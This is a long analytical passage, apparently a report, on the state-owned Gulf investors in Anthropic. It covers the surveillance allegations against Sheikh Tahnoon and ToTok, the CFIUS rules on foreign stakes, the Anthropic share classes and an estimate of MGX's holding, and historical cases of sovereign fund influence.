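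Marczak describes his method in Cybereason's podcast episode *ToTok, Part 2*. He found al-Rumaithi's birthday in a voter record and matched it to news stories about a martial arts fighter, which described the fighter as the sheikh's adopted son. He also found that ToTok was earlier called Group 42 IM. One match like this could be a coincidence, but three directors with ties to the same man are hard to explain that way.

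ToTok's co-founder, Giacomo Ziani, told the Associated Press that the app did not collect conversations and that he knew of no intelligence connection. Emirati authorities said they prohibit unlawful interception. G42 denied any connection to DarkMatter, an Emirati security firm that had hired former American spies, although G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had run a DarkMatter subsidiary for years.

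Only one of the claims about ToTok The Intercept repeats is directly about AI. An engineer who had worked at G42 told WIRED, for its 2025 profile of Sheikh Tahnoon, that AI analysed all of ToTok's voice, video and text chats for anything the government found suspicious. This is very close to the automated repression Amodei fears, but the account comes from one unnamed person.

An older case may be better evidence against the sheikh himself. In 2012 somebody attacked an Emirati activist with spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team, and researchers traced it to Sheikh Tahnoon's offices. Marczak says company documents that hackers later leaked showed that an organisation under the sheikh had bought licences to spy on 1,000 people at once. The licences don't show how many people it actually spied on.

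This history makes it likely that the chairman of MGX, one of Anthropic's investors, has overseen the surveillance of dissidents. The events took place years before MGX existed, and they don't show that MGX has spied on anyone.

One possible defence, that American intelligence examined Sheikh Tahnoon's companies and was willing to work with him, addresses only the concern about China. Outlook India summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into a CIA operative who first put G42 under surveillance and then advised the sheikh on how to win Washington's trust. G42 removed Chinese technology from its systems as a result. The operative was trying to keep American technology from reaching Beijing, and the sheikh could satisfy the CIA on that point without changing how his government treats its critics.

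A better defence is that a small stake in Anthropic gives MGX no surveillance tools. It does not let MGX read people's conversations with Claude or copy the model. The Intercept concedes that the UAE's stake is probably small and its influence limited.

### Claude at G42 and MGX

That defence would be stronger if Abu Dhabi's companies only owned shares. The Intercept found that G42 and MGX had also set up staff access to Claude, based on records in the domain name system (DNS), the public directory that links website names to numerical addresses.

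Companies often add a DNS record to prove to a software supplier that they own a web address before creating staff accounts. Such records are good evidence that somebody in charge of the two companies' systems set up access. They do not show how many employees use Claude or what they use it for. Many ordinary companies use it to write code and summarise documents.

Selling Claude to G42 would not contradict what Amodei told his staff either. In a part of the memo that Tangermann quotes, Amodei called serving the Middle East commercially a "pure positive", as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its acceptable use policy.

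This makes enforcement important. If G42 used Claude to monitor dissidents, Anthropic would have to restrict or cut off a customer whose chairman also chairs one of Anthropic's investors. There is no evidence that G42 has misused Claude or that Anthropic has treated it leniently. But outsiders have no way to check, and Anthropic did not say whether G42 is a customer or how it would handle such a conflict.

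The critics' emphasis on shares may therefore be slightly misplaced. A security service could get direct help from Claude but not from a small shareholding in Anthropic. The investment matters mainly because it might make Anthropic less willing to refuse such a customer.

### Whether one abandoned limit leads to others

When Anthropic ruled out Saudi money in 2024, GZERO Media took this as a sign that some American AI companies would be wary of the risks of Gulf investment. Sixteen months later Amodei told staff that he would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. Tangermann called this "a major reversal".

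That overstates the change. Anthropic's founders never promised to refuse Emirati money, and they had let Mubadala buy Anthropic shares from FTX. In 2025, Anthropic went from tolerating an Emirati shareholder that somebody else had found to looking for one itself.

The critics' argument does not depend on a broken promise. A company could apply Amodei's race-to-the-bottom reasoning to almost any expensive limit, including one on selling AI for surveillance. If competition was enough to justify taking Gulf money, critics see no reason to expect Anthropic to keep its other limits under the same pressure.

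Anthropic's defenders can answer that it weighs each case. It kept costly filters against biological weapons and refused the Pentagon's demands, so it does not give in whenever restraint is expensive. But its revised safety policy of early 2026 dropped what many people had understood as a commitment to pause development if the risks became too high. Critics had expected Anthropic to hold to that limit on its own models more firmly than to any limit on who could invest.

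These few cases show that some of Anthropic's limits depend on its leaders' judgement at the time. A published cap on state ownership, or a rule for handling requests from investors, would give outsiders something firmer to rely on. The cases do not show that taking Gulf money made Anthropic more likely to give up other limits, because the same competitive pressure could explain both the investment and the new safety policy.

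## The American policy case for and against Gulf investment

Amodei and his critics argue about what Anthropic should do. Many officials and analysts in Washington think governments should decide whether companies take Gulf money, because the same Gulf funds back several leading AI companies and one company's refusal would change little. They think Gulf money helps the United States if it ties the Gulf states to American technology and draws them away from China's.

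Administrations of both parties have acted on this view. In June 2023 the Biden White House arranged meetings between Sheikh Tahnoon and executives from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to Phenomenal World. In February 2025 President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, which called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment. It also promised to encourage investors from allies and partners that "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) explains.

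### Tying the Gulf to American technology

CSIS, a Washington think tank whose researchers visited the UAE in late 2024, gives the fullest account of the reasoning in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. The paper describes the UAE as a "swing state" that could work with either the United States or China. China cannot yet match American AI chips, models and cloud services at scale, so Washington can attach conditions to them, such as tighter security and fewer Chinese partners. The UAE intends to build an AI industry in any case, and if Washington refused to supply it, China might.

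G42 is the main evidence that such conditions work. The company sold its Chinese shareholdings and told the researchers that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one of its representatives admitted that much of this equipment had already lost considerable value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei machines. In late 2024 the American government reportedly licensed shipments of advanced Nvidia chips to a data centre that Microsoft operates in the UAE.

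The Trump administration applied the same idea on a much larger scale. During the president's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI partnership built around a new data centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. It would be the largest AI campus outside the United States. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, the UAE promised to help pay for data centres of equal power in the United States.

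Supporters of Gulf investment can point out that Washington still controls the supply of AI chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42, about a third of G42's planned annual share. The UAE also has a lot to lose from a break with the United States, since it wants AI to produce 20 per cent of its non-oil economy by 2031.

The argument is weaker for shares. The United States can withhold next year's chips, but MGX has already paid for its shares in Anthropic. The United States could freeze those shares, but MGX's gain on them is little more than 1 per cent of the $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth that Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly oversees, according to CSIS. Losing that gain probably wouldn't decide the UAE's foreign policy. The strategic case is therefore stronger for large Gulf data centres, which Anthropic had opposed, than for the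 kind of investment it accepted.

Gulf investment in shares has some advantages for Washington. It brings capital to American laboratories without moving any computing abroad. Phenomenal World notes that the Gulf's earlier stakes in Silicon Valley brought little technology back to the region, which helps explain why its governments now want data centres as well. Data centres in the Gulf are also exposed to war, as when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States and Israel.

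### Which foreign stakes CFIUS can review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, checks individual foreign investments. It can review deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business, and smaller investments that come with certain rights in a sensitive business.

Control means the power to decide important matters, whether through votes, board seats, contracts or other arrangements. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) exempts holdings of 10 per cent or less of the votes from this category if the investor holds them purely as a passive investment. Ten per cent of Anthropic was worth $38 billion in February 2026, more than the whole of Series G. Even if MGX had made its entire reported profit on shares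 from that round, which would have required about $7.3 billion, it would have bought only

7.3 ÷ 380 ≈ 1.9 per cent.

A small stake like this can still fall under the second category if the company is a "TID U.S. business", where TID stands for technology, infrastructure and data. A company qualifies if it develops critical technologies, has a role in certain critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data about American citizens.

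Anthropic probably qualifies because of the data it holds. Identifiable records on subjects such as health or personal finances generally count once a company holds them on more than a million people, and users tell Claude about their illnesses and debts.

It is less clear whether Claude is a critical technology, a category that covers mostly items American export rules already control for security reasons. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models may fall under those rules, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline (Fortune, 2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. The episode suggests that officials regard the strongest models as sensitive, but it came four months after Series G. A temporary order also does not necessarily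 make a model a critical technology under the CFIUS rules.

If the company is sensitive, CFIUS can review a foreign stake of any size that gives the investor at least one of three things. The rule, which FindLaw reproduces, lists them as:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, the right to nominate a director, or the right to send an observer
- a part in important decisions about the company's sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

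Suppose MGX put $500 million into Series G and got 0.13 per cent of Anthropic. If it received only shares and ordinary financial reports, the purchase would be passive and CFIUS could not review it. If a side letter also let MGX send an observer to board meetings, CFIUS could review the purchase, even though the stake would be the same size.

The test has a gap for AI. The Treasury's rules define technical information largely as what someone would need to make a critical technology. If Claude models do not legally count as one, an investor might be able to learn how Anthropic trains them without meeting the first condition.

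The test also does not cover what Amodei called soft power. It depends only on the rights an investor holds, so a legally passive fund can still influence a company that hopes for more of its money.

Government money invested through a private fund usually falls outside the test too. In an example from the federal regulations, a foreign investor puts money into a fund and sits on its advisory board. CFIUS has no power over the investor's indirect stake in the company as long as the investor does not control the fund and has none of the three rights. The same would apply to any Gulf money that reached Anthropic through a firm like Dragoneer on similar terms.

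### When a state-owned investor has to file

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. Two rules can make one compulsory for a state-owned investor.

The first concerns large stakes. An investor must file if it is buying at least 25 per cent of the votes in a sensitive business and a single foreign government owns at least 49 per cent of the investor. GIC, Temasek and QIA meet the ownership condition, and MGX may too. But a quarter of Anthropic would have cost about $95 billion in February, so none of them came close to the 25 per cent threshold.

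The second rule covers critical technologies that the company would need American permission to export to the investor. It has no 25 per cent threshold for an investor that buys directly, but it applies only to deals that CFIUS could review. A passive stake is exempt however advanced the technology is. If exporting Claude to MGX needed permission and MGX got a board observer, the $500 million purchase would probably require a filing. The current text on the eCFR sets out some exceptions.

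Parties can submit either a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, and an investigation can add 45 days. CFIUS can negotiate conditions, such as limits on access to information, or refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it. If CFIUS clears a deal, the government normally can't reopen it unless the parties misled the committee or broke its conditions.

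### Whether CFIUS reviewed the February round

No CFIUS review of Series G is publicly known, but one may have taken place. The law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, including the fact that anyone has filed, according to its annual report for 2025. Companies may announce a clearance themselves, as the American chipmaker Cerebras did in 2025 after a review of G42's investment.

The timing makes a compulsory filing for MGX unlikely. Such a filing is due at least 30 days before a deal closes. On 10 February, Bloomberg reported that MGX had not made a final decision, and Anthropic announced the round two days later. But MGX's purchase could have closed after the announcement, and any of the state investors could have filed voluntarily.

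A voluntary filing with CFIUS would have faced delays. According to Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a government shutdown from February to the end of April left the committee with a large backlog.

The simplest explanation for the silence is that the state investors bought passive stakes and had no reason to file with CFIUS, but that can't be confirmed without the terms of their purchases. CFIUS could still open a review if it suspected that an investor had received more than a passive stake. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) reports that the committee has become better at pursuing deals that nobody reported to it.

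### What the Known Investor programme changes

In May 2025 the Treasury announced a "Known Investor" programme to speed up reviews for investors it trusts. An investor would answer a long questionnaire in advance, so CFIUS would already know who owned and ran it when reviewing a deal. The committee began a voluntary pilot with some of its most frequent filers but has not named them.

In February 2026, the month of the Series G, the Treasury published its proposed conditions for joining the CFIUS Known Investor Program. Applicants would need a history of filings, a clean record of complying with CFIUS, and few links to China or other adversaries through their owners, managers, staff and suppliers. Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the conditions do not limit the programme to a list of countries.

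MGX might find some of this difficult because it launched only in 2024, so its filing history is short, and because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also oversees Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that took over G42's Chinese investments. A review could miss that connection if it covered only MGX and not the other entities he runs.

The programme would shorten reviews without changing which deals CFIUS can examine, so a passive stake in Anthropic would remain outside CFIUS's reach whether or not the buyer had joined. The law firm Pillsbury says membership would not guarantee approval of any deal. The full programme was not in force for Series G. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reports that the Treasury expected to start it in 2027.

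### The Senate minority's case

Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee argue that the administration has favoured the UAE at the expense of American security. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* begins with Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use its digital currency to make a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Democrats then list ten government actions that benefited the UAE or companies linked to it:

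| Subject | Actions |
|---|---|
| Foreign investment | CFIUS's approval of G42's investment in Cerebras (March 2025); the Known Investor pilot (May 2025); MGX's 15 per cent stake in TikTok's American business (January 2026) |
| Chips | The end of Biden's limits on chip exports (May 2025); the preliminary deal for 500,000 chips (May 2025); the approval of 35,000 chips for G42 (November 2025); G42's role in a State Department programme on chip security (February 2026) |
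| Arms and cryptocurrency | A $1.4 billion arms sale (May 2025); the end of a federal lawsuit against Binance (May 2025); a pardon for Binance's founder (October 2025) |

Anthropic's funding rounds are not on the list, but they involve the same fund and sheikh. The Democrats suggest that payments to the president's family may have bought favourable decisions. Their evidence is mostly timing. For example, the Treasury announced the Known Investor pilot less than a week after the Binance deal, and the UAE had reportedly spent years lobbying for faster reviews.

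The timing of the payments can't show that they caused the decisions. Biden's officials were licensing chips for the UAE and encouraging its ties with American AI companies before World Liberty's deal with the sheikh, so Trump had strategic reasons to continue. But the Democrats are right that the conflict of interest is serious. Officials who owed nothing to Abu Dhabi might have made the same decisions, but the public would have had more reason to trust those decisions.

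The claim that investment screening has become looser rests on a few cases. CFIUS approved G42's investment in Cerebras, but only after a review that delayed the chipmaker's planned stock market listing. Across all countries, about 55 per cent of full notices went on to an investigation in 2025, 56 per cent in 2024 and 55 per cent in 2023, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report for 2025* (2026). These figures show no sign of a general loosening, but special treatment for a few Gulf investors would not show up in them because Gulf deals are only part of the total.

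There is stronger evidence that Washington relaxed its chip policy. The May 2025 agreement would let the UAE import three or four times as many advanced chips as Biden's rules would have allowed.

### How technology might reach China

The Democrats cite reports that American intelligence found that G42 provided technology that China used to improve its missiles. If the reports are accurate, this is the most direct evidence that technology given to Abu Dhabi can reach China. The intelligence is secret, and the reports concern G42, not MGX.

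Chips could help China without leaving the UAE, because a customer in another country can rent computing power over the internet. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes export controls that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026, covering some remote use of foreign data centres. The rule is evidence that the administration has tightened some controls as well as relaxing others.

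Someone might also copy a model hosted in Abu Dhabi. CSIS researchers toured a G42 data centre and found no evidence against the company's statement that its security matched normal American commercial standards. But they doubted these would be enough against state-backed hackers as AI improves.

Anthropic shares are a much less likely route for leaks. A passive shareholder gets no model weights, computing power or technical information to pass on. The danger would grow if MGX obtained technical briefings or used its shareholding to win a data centre deal. Most of the Senate minority's evidence on leaks therefore supports strict controls on chips and hosting, and close attention to side agreements, more than it supports a ban on small shareholdings.

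### The Gulf states' loyalties

Supporters of the partnership assume that dependence on the United States will keep the UAE loyal. Emirati officials encouraged this belief when they met CSIS's researchers, and one said, "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S." The officials had an obvious interest in giving that impression, and the UAE embassy had helped arrange some of the meetings.

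The Senate Democrats assume that Abu Dhabi will keep working with China wherever it can. The transfer of G42's Chinese investments to Lunate supports this assumption, since a real break with China would not have left the holdings with the same sheikh. China is also the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023, and the Emirati state telecoms company e& works with both Huawei and Microsoft.

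The two accounts can be reconciled. One senior Emirati official told CSIS that the UAE had to separate from China in an "isolated part of our economy", meaning sensitive technology, while keeping its other ties. A government could sincerely follow that policy while American chips were better. If China caught up, the reason for the separation would weaken, and by then the UAE might have a huge data centre campus full of American equipment. CSIS recommended supporting Microsoft's projects in the UAE but remaining cautious about the country's wider ambitions.

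Neither side says much about the other state investors in Series G. Qatar signed the same American declaration on AI supply chains as the UAE, but has no equivalent of G42's history with Chinese technology. The Senate Democrats' evidence is about Abu Dhabi and gives little reason to expect leaks through QIA, GIC or Temasek.

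## How much influence the state investors can have

A shareholder's formal power comes from votes, board seats and contracts. Anthropic's state-owned investors probably had little of it when they bought their shares in February 2026, and their votes have given them almost none since the November listing. Informal power, which Amodei worried about in his memo, is harder to rule out because it leaves few records.

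### Formal power before the listing

Anthropic's preferred shareholders could not choose most of the board, even if they all agreed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, had the right to elect four of the seven directors. Zinner dates this right to February 2026, under Anthropic's charter as a private company. Companies usually amend their charter to create each new series of preferred stock, so the Series G investors probably knew about the trust's majority when they bought.

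When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It did not give the threshold. A fund with 1 or 2 per cent of the votes could have joined such a majority, but it would have needed most of the other voting shareholders to join too.

A contract can give a small investor more power than its votes do. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an investors' rights agreement among the 33 exhibits to the first version of the prospectus. Such agreements usually entitle larger investors to regular private financial reports until the company lists, and to the company's help in selling their shares afterward.

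A state fund could also have had a side letter, and companies do not have to publish every such letter. No state investor is known to have had a board seat or an observer, but Anthropic has given an investor a seat before. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital joined the board after her firm led the 2023 round.

### The five classes of shares

Since the listing, Anthropic has had five classes of common stock. The table follows the amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on 17 November.

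| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
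| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the "general vote", which covers matters that go to shareholders as a whole, so it outvotes all other shares combined. The founders' actual majority is larger because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without diluting the Class F vote.

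The general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four and can generally remove them. Its trustees choose new trustees for renewable one-year terms, so investors have no say in who serves. Four of the five trustee positions are filled. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

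Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Outside investors have no part in overruling the trust or in the shift of control to it.

Class A holders could gain power in two situations. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. Class A holders would then decide the general vote, but the trust would still choose most of the board.

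Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also lets anyone with at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the company's public purpose. MGX could bring such a case, as could a moderately wealthy individual.

### Holders above 5 per cent

Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's outstanding shares and Google 13.4 per cent, according to the final prospectus, which Zinner cites. These figures are slightly too high because they leave out the extra shares the underwriting banks bought. Both companies hold Class N shares, which carry no ordinary votes.

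Rijo reports that Amazon agreed to cap its stake at 12 per cent, which seems to conflict with the 14.6 per cent given in the prospectus. The two figures may use different totals. The prospectus figure is a share of the stock outstanding now. If the total also includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive, Amazon's stake falls to just under 12 per cent. That would be within the cap, but this explanation is a guess.

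A prospectus must name every investor that the company knows to own more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares. Press accounts of Anthropic's largest outside holders focus on Amazon and Google, and no state-owned investor is known to be above the threshold. A state-owned investor is unlikely to hold that much because of the cost. Anthropic has roughly 9 billion Class A shares, and 5 per cent of them, or 450 million, would have cost $11.7 billion at the main Series G price, more than a third of the round.

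GIC is the state fund most likely to come close, because it invested in Series F and co-led Series G and Series H. If it put $2.5 billion into each of the three rounds, as much as Coatue put into Series G, it would have about 316 million shares, or 3.5 per cent of Class A, at the prices after the September share split.

GIC may have bought some of its shares more cheaply than that. In *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*, Faisal (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on GIC and two other investors and says their early bets are worth about 15 times what they paid. At the listing price of $83, that implies a purchase at around $5.50 a share, compared with $14.10 in the Series F. Either GIC invested before Anthropic first named it as an investor, or the figure describes Notable Capital, another investor in the article, which bought in March 2025.

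### An estimate of MGX's stake

MGX has not published how many Anthropic shares it owns, but its reported gain of about $20 billion at $97.17 a share makes an estimate possible. The gain on each share cannot be more than the price, so even if MGX had paid nothing it would need

$20 billion ÷ $97.17 ≈ 206 million shares.

To turn this into a percentage, we need the total number of shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), which uses an earlier amendment to the prospectus, lists about 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering and another 2.85 billion that options and employee stock awards could add. Anthropic then sold about 300 million more shares in the offering than the amendment planned. It also sold 313 million in the private placement, according to its closing announcement, though the earlier count may already include some of these.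 Including the options and awards, the total is between 16.2 billion and 16.6 billion shares.

At $83 a share, a press valuation of $1.5 trillion implies a higher count of about 18 billion shares. The estimate here uses 17 billion, which is between the two counts.

The next table repeats the calculation with different average costs. All the prices are adjusted for the split.

| Assumed average cost | Shares needed for a $20 billion gain | Total cost | Share of Anthropic |
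|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (lower limit) | 206 million | nothing | 1.2% |
| $3.00 (FTX sale, 2024) | 212 million | $0.6 billion | 1.2% |
| $25.91 (Series G) | 281 million | $7.3 billion | 1.7% |
| $58.90 (Series H) | 523 million | $30.8 billion | 3.1% |

The last row is very unlikely because MGX would have had to supply nearly half of the $65 billion in Series H, a round it did not lead. The $7.3 billion in the third row also looks too high compared with the hundreds of millions that Bloomberg reported for Series G.

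MGX most likely has a mixture of cheap and expensive shares. If it counts the 167 million or so that Mubadala bought from FTX as its own, they account for $15.7 billion of the gain, and it needs another $4.3 billion of gains from later purchases:

- If it made all of those at the Series G price, it bought about 60 million more shares and has 227 million in total.
- If it made all of them at the Series H price, it bought about 113 million more and has 279 million in total.

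MGX would then own between 1.3 and 1.6 per cent of Anthropic. At the listing price the stake would be worth $19 billion to $23 billion, less than the $25 billion that Dina gives for Menlo and for Lightspeed. The stake could be somewhat larger, because MGX also bought shares in the listing itself. The estimate is based on profit, and these shares add little to it because they had gained only $14.17 each by the first day's close. Spending $1 billion at the listing price would have bought about 0.07 per cent of the company.

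### What the stake is worth in votes

If all of MGX's shares are Class A, it has between 2.5 and 3.1 per cent of that class. Class A as a whole has 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so MGX's part of that vote is

2.5% × 0.499 ≈ 1.3% at the low end, and 3.1% × 0.499 ≈ 1.5% at the high end.

This assumes about 9 billion Class A shares. That is the total number of shares outstanding minus the stakes of Amazon and Google, the 847 million Class N shares that Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund, and some smaller Class N holdings. An error of a billion shares either way would change MGX's vote by about 0.2 percentage points.

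MGX might have fewer votes than this. The shares that FTX sold carried no votes in 2024, and it is unclear whether they became Class A or Class N at the listing. If they are Class N, MGX has 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of the general vote. Class N shares usually become Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer could get votes that MGX does not have.

None of these percentages changes the outcome of a vote. If GIC, Temasek, MGX and QIA together owned a billion Class A shares, which is probably more than they have, and always voted the same way, they would have about 5.5 per cent of the general vote. The founders would still have a majority without them. Each founder owns about as many shares as MGX does on this estimate.

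If the Class F share disappeared, MGX's part of the general vote would double to about 3 per cent, which could matter in a close contest for one of the three seats that shareholders elect. State investors therefore have slightly more reason to care about the founders' departure than about anything now up for a vote.

### When state funds have had influence elsewhere

Research on sovereign wealth funds suggests that most small stakes change little. The economists Jason Kotter and Ugur Lel found in 2011 that the funds, like passive institutional investors, had no substantial effect on the long-run performance or governance of the companies they invested in.

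In 2015 Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson compared investments by sovereign funds with similar ones by private investors. Share prices rose in both cases, but by less when the buyer was a sovereign fund. The gap was wider when the fund took a board seat, or when a fund under tight government control bought a bigger stake. The economists took this to mean that shareholders expected political interference to lower the company's value.

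These studies measure prices, profits and governance, so they could easily miss a favour that matters to a government but not to other shareholders. Individual cases show more about how influence works.

**Qatar and Xstrata.** In 2012 the commodities trader Glencore offered 2.8 of its shares for each share of the mining company Xstrata in a proposed merger. QIA's investment arm, which had built up about 12 per cent of Xstrata, asked for 3.25. Glencore raised its offer to 3.05, and Qatar accepted.

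Qatar succeeded because of the voting rules. The merger needed 75 per cent of the votes cast, and Glencore could not vote its own 34 per cent of Xstrata. Qatar therefore had about 18 per cent of the eligible votes and needed only a few allies to block the deal. It wanted a better price, as any shareholder might. No state fund has a comparable veto at Anthropic.

**Abu Dhabi and AMD.** Mubadala paid $622 million for about 8 per cent of the American chipmaker AMD in November 2007. Less than a year later AMD, which was short of cash, agreed to move its factories into a joint venture with ATIC, another Abu Dhabi state company. The venture became GlobalFoundries, one of the world's largest contract chipmakers. The Mubadala subsidiary that bought Anthropic shares from FTX still has ATIC in its name.

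In AMD's case, Mubadala's small shareholding came before a much larger industrial deal, which is close to what critics fear from MGX. But AMD's need for money explains the deal better than Mubadala's voting power does. Abu Dhabi also planned a chip factory at home, but GlobalFoundries never built it, even though the emirate controlled the company by then. The company built its big new plant in New York State.

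Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund put $3.5 billion into Uber in 2016 and got a board seat for its head, Yasir al-Rumayyan. After Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, withdrew from an investment conference in Riyadh. A year later he told Axios that the killing was a "mistake" and compared it to a fatal accident with one of Uber's self-driving cars, but he took the remark back within a day.

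Nobody has shown that the Saudis asked him to say it. The remark is still a plausible example of soft power, because an executive who sits on a board with a government's representative may get used to making excuses for that government. Uber had been listed on the New York Stock Exchange for six months by then, so a listing does not remove this kind of influence. But the Saudi fund had a larger stake than MGX appears to have, and it had the board seat.

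### Future money and the threat to sell

A state fund can pressure a company by attaching conditions to its next investment. MGX, which aims to manage more than $100 billion, could in principle invest much more in Anthropic. But its reported contribution to Series G was a small part of the round, and Anthropic has since raised far more from others.

AMD was in a much weaker position in 2008, because few other investors wanted to finance its factories. GIC probably had more of this power over Anthropic than MGX did, because a lead investor that drops out of the next round can make others suspect that something is wrong.

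An investor can also threaten to sell its existing shares. Before the listing this threat was weak, because private companies can usually restrict transfers. The investor's obvious alternative was to stay out of the next round. After the listing, MGX can sell to anyone once any agreement not to sell in the first months has expired.

MGX's estimated holding equals a fifth to a quarter of all the shares sold to the public in the offering. If MGX sold it quickly, the share price would probably fall. Anthropic would not lose any cash, but its employees' shares and options would be worth less, and the company would raise less from any new shares it sold.

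Threatening to sell would also hurt MGX. If it held 250 million shares at $88.91, the price at the end of the first week, and its threat caused a 5 per cent fall, it would lose about $1.1 billion on paper before selling anything. An investor that only wanted to exit would do better to sell slowly and say nothing. The threat is more credible from a government that would accept a loss for political reasons, but Anthropic could wait for the price to recover. GIC has said it will stay invested after the listing.

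### Access and business at home

Large investors can often get a meeting with a company's executives when ordinary customers cannot. Amodei met MGX's representatives before MGX invested. MGX's leadership also follows Anthropic closely. According to Semafor, Sheikh Tahnoon chaired an MGX board meeting on 25 May 2026, three days before Anthropic announced Series H. Varghese reports that MGX's directors reviewed the investment again in October and noted Anthropic's strong revenue growth.

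This is ordinary for an investor, and revenue figures are not secret technical knowledge. The access matters more because Sheikh Tahnoon, who also chairs G42, could bring up data centres or government contracts in the same conversation.

*Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing coincided with a visit by an Emirati delegation that hoped to deepen ties with American companies. Emirati officials can now cite MGX's successful investment when asking Anthropic for something else.

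Government contracts for Claude would probably give the UAE little influence. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If Emirati government bodies and state companies spent $500 million a year on Claude, that would be less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and the company would notice losing it but could afford to.

Computing capacity could matter more, because Anthropic needs so much of it. Varghese reports that MGX and its partners have completed their purchase of Aligned Data Centers, an American developer, and committed another $5 billion to expand it. If Anthropic came to depend on Aligned's buildings, MGX would have influence as a part-owner of Anthropic's landlord. Unlike a Class A share, a lease can specify what happens when a tenant misses a payment or wants more space.

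Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether any of this had affected Anthropic, because they wouldn't see a plan the company had dropped to avoid annoying an investor. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper doesn't mention the UAE. That could be deference to MGX, but the company was already focusing on China before it named MGX as an investor.

### How the listing changes the soft-power worry

Amodei wrote the memo when Anthropic raised money by persuading a limited number of rich investors to join each round. Any of them could make a request before deciding whether to invest. In a public offering, banks collect orders from many buyers at one price, so one buyer would find it much harder to attach a condition. The hope of future money therefore gives investors less influence now than it did in 2025.

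The state investors' influence has not disappeared, because a listed company can still negotiate with chosen investors. Anthropic did so in the $26 billion private placement, though none of the four state-owned investors took part. If Anthropic needs a very large sum quickly, it could make a similar deal with a Gulf fund.

The listing also limits what the company can tell state investors privately. American rules generally bar a listed company from giving important information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential. Executives can still meet MGX, but they cannot tell it about the next quarter's revenue without such an agreement.

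Outsiders should also learn more about who owns what. Large investment managers have to report their American-listed shares every quarter, and Temasek and Mubadala already do. Reports of holdings at the end of 2026 are due in mid-February 2027. It is unclear whether MGX will file its own report or have its shares included in another manager's, but a filing could replace the estimate above with a reported figure.

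By listing on Nasdaq, Anthropic gave up most of its control over who its shareholders are. It could keep Saudi Arabia out of a private round, but the Saudi Public Investment Fund can now buy Class A shares like anyone else. This strengthens the objection to enriching authoritarian governments but weakens the concern about their influence, because a fund that buys on the exchange pays another shareholder, not Anthropic, and has no future funding round to bargain over.

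## Whether Anthropic needed the money and kept its limits

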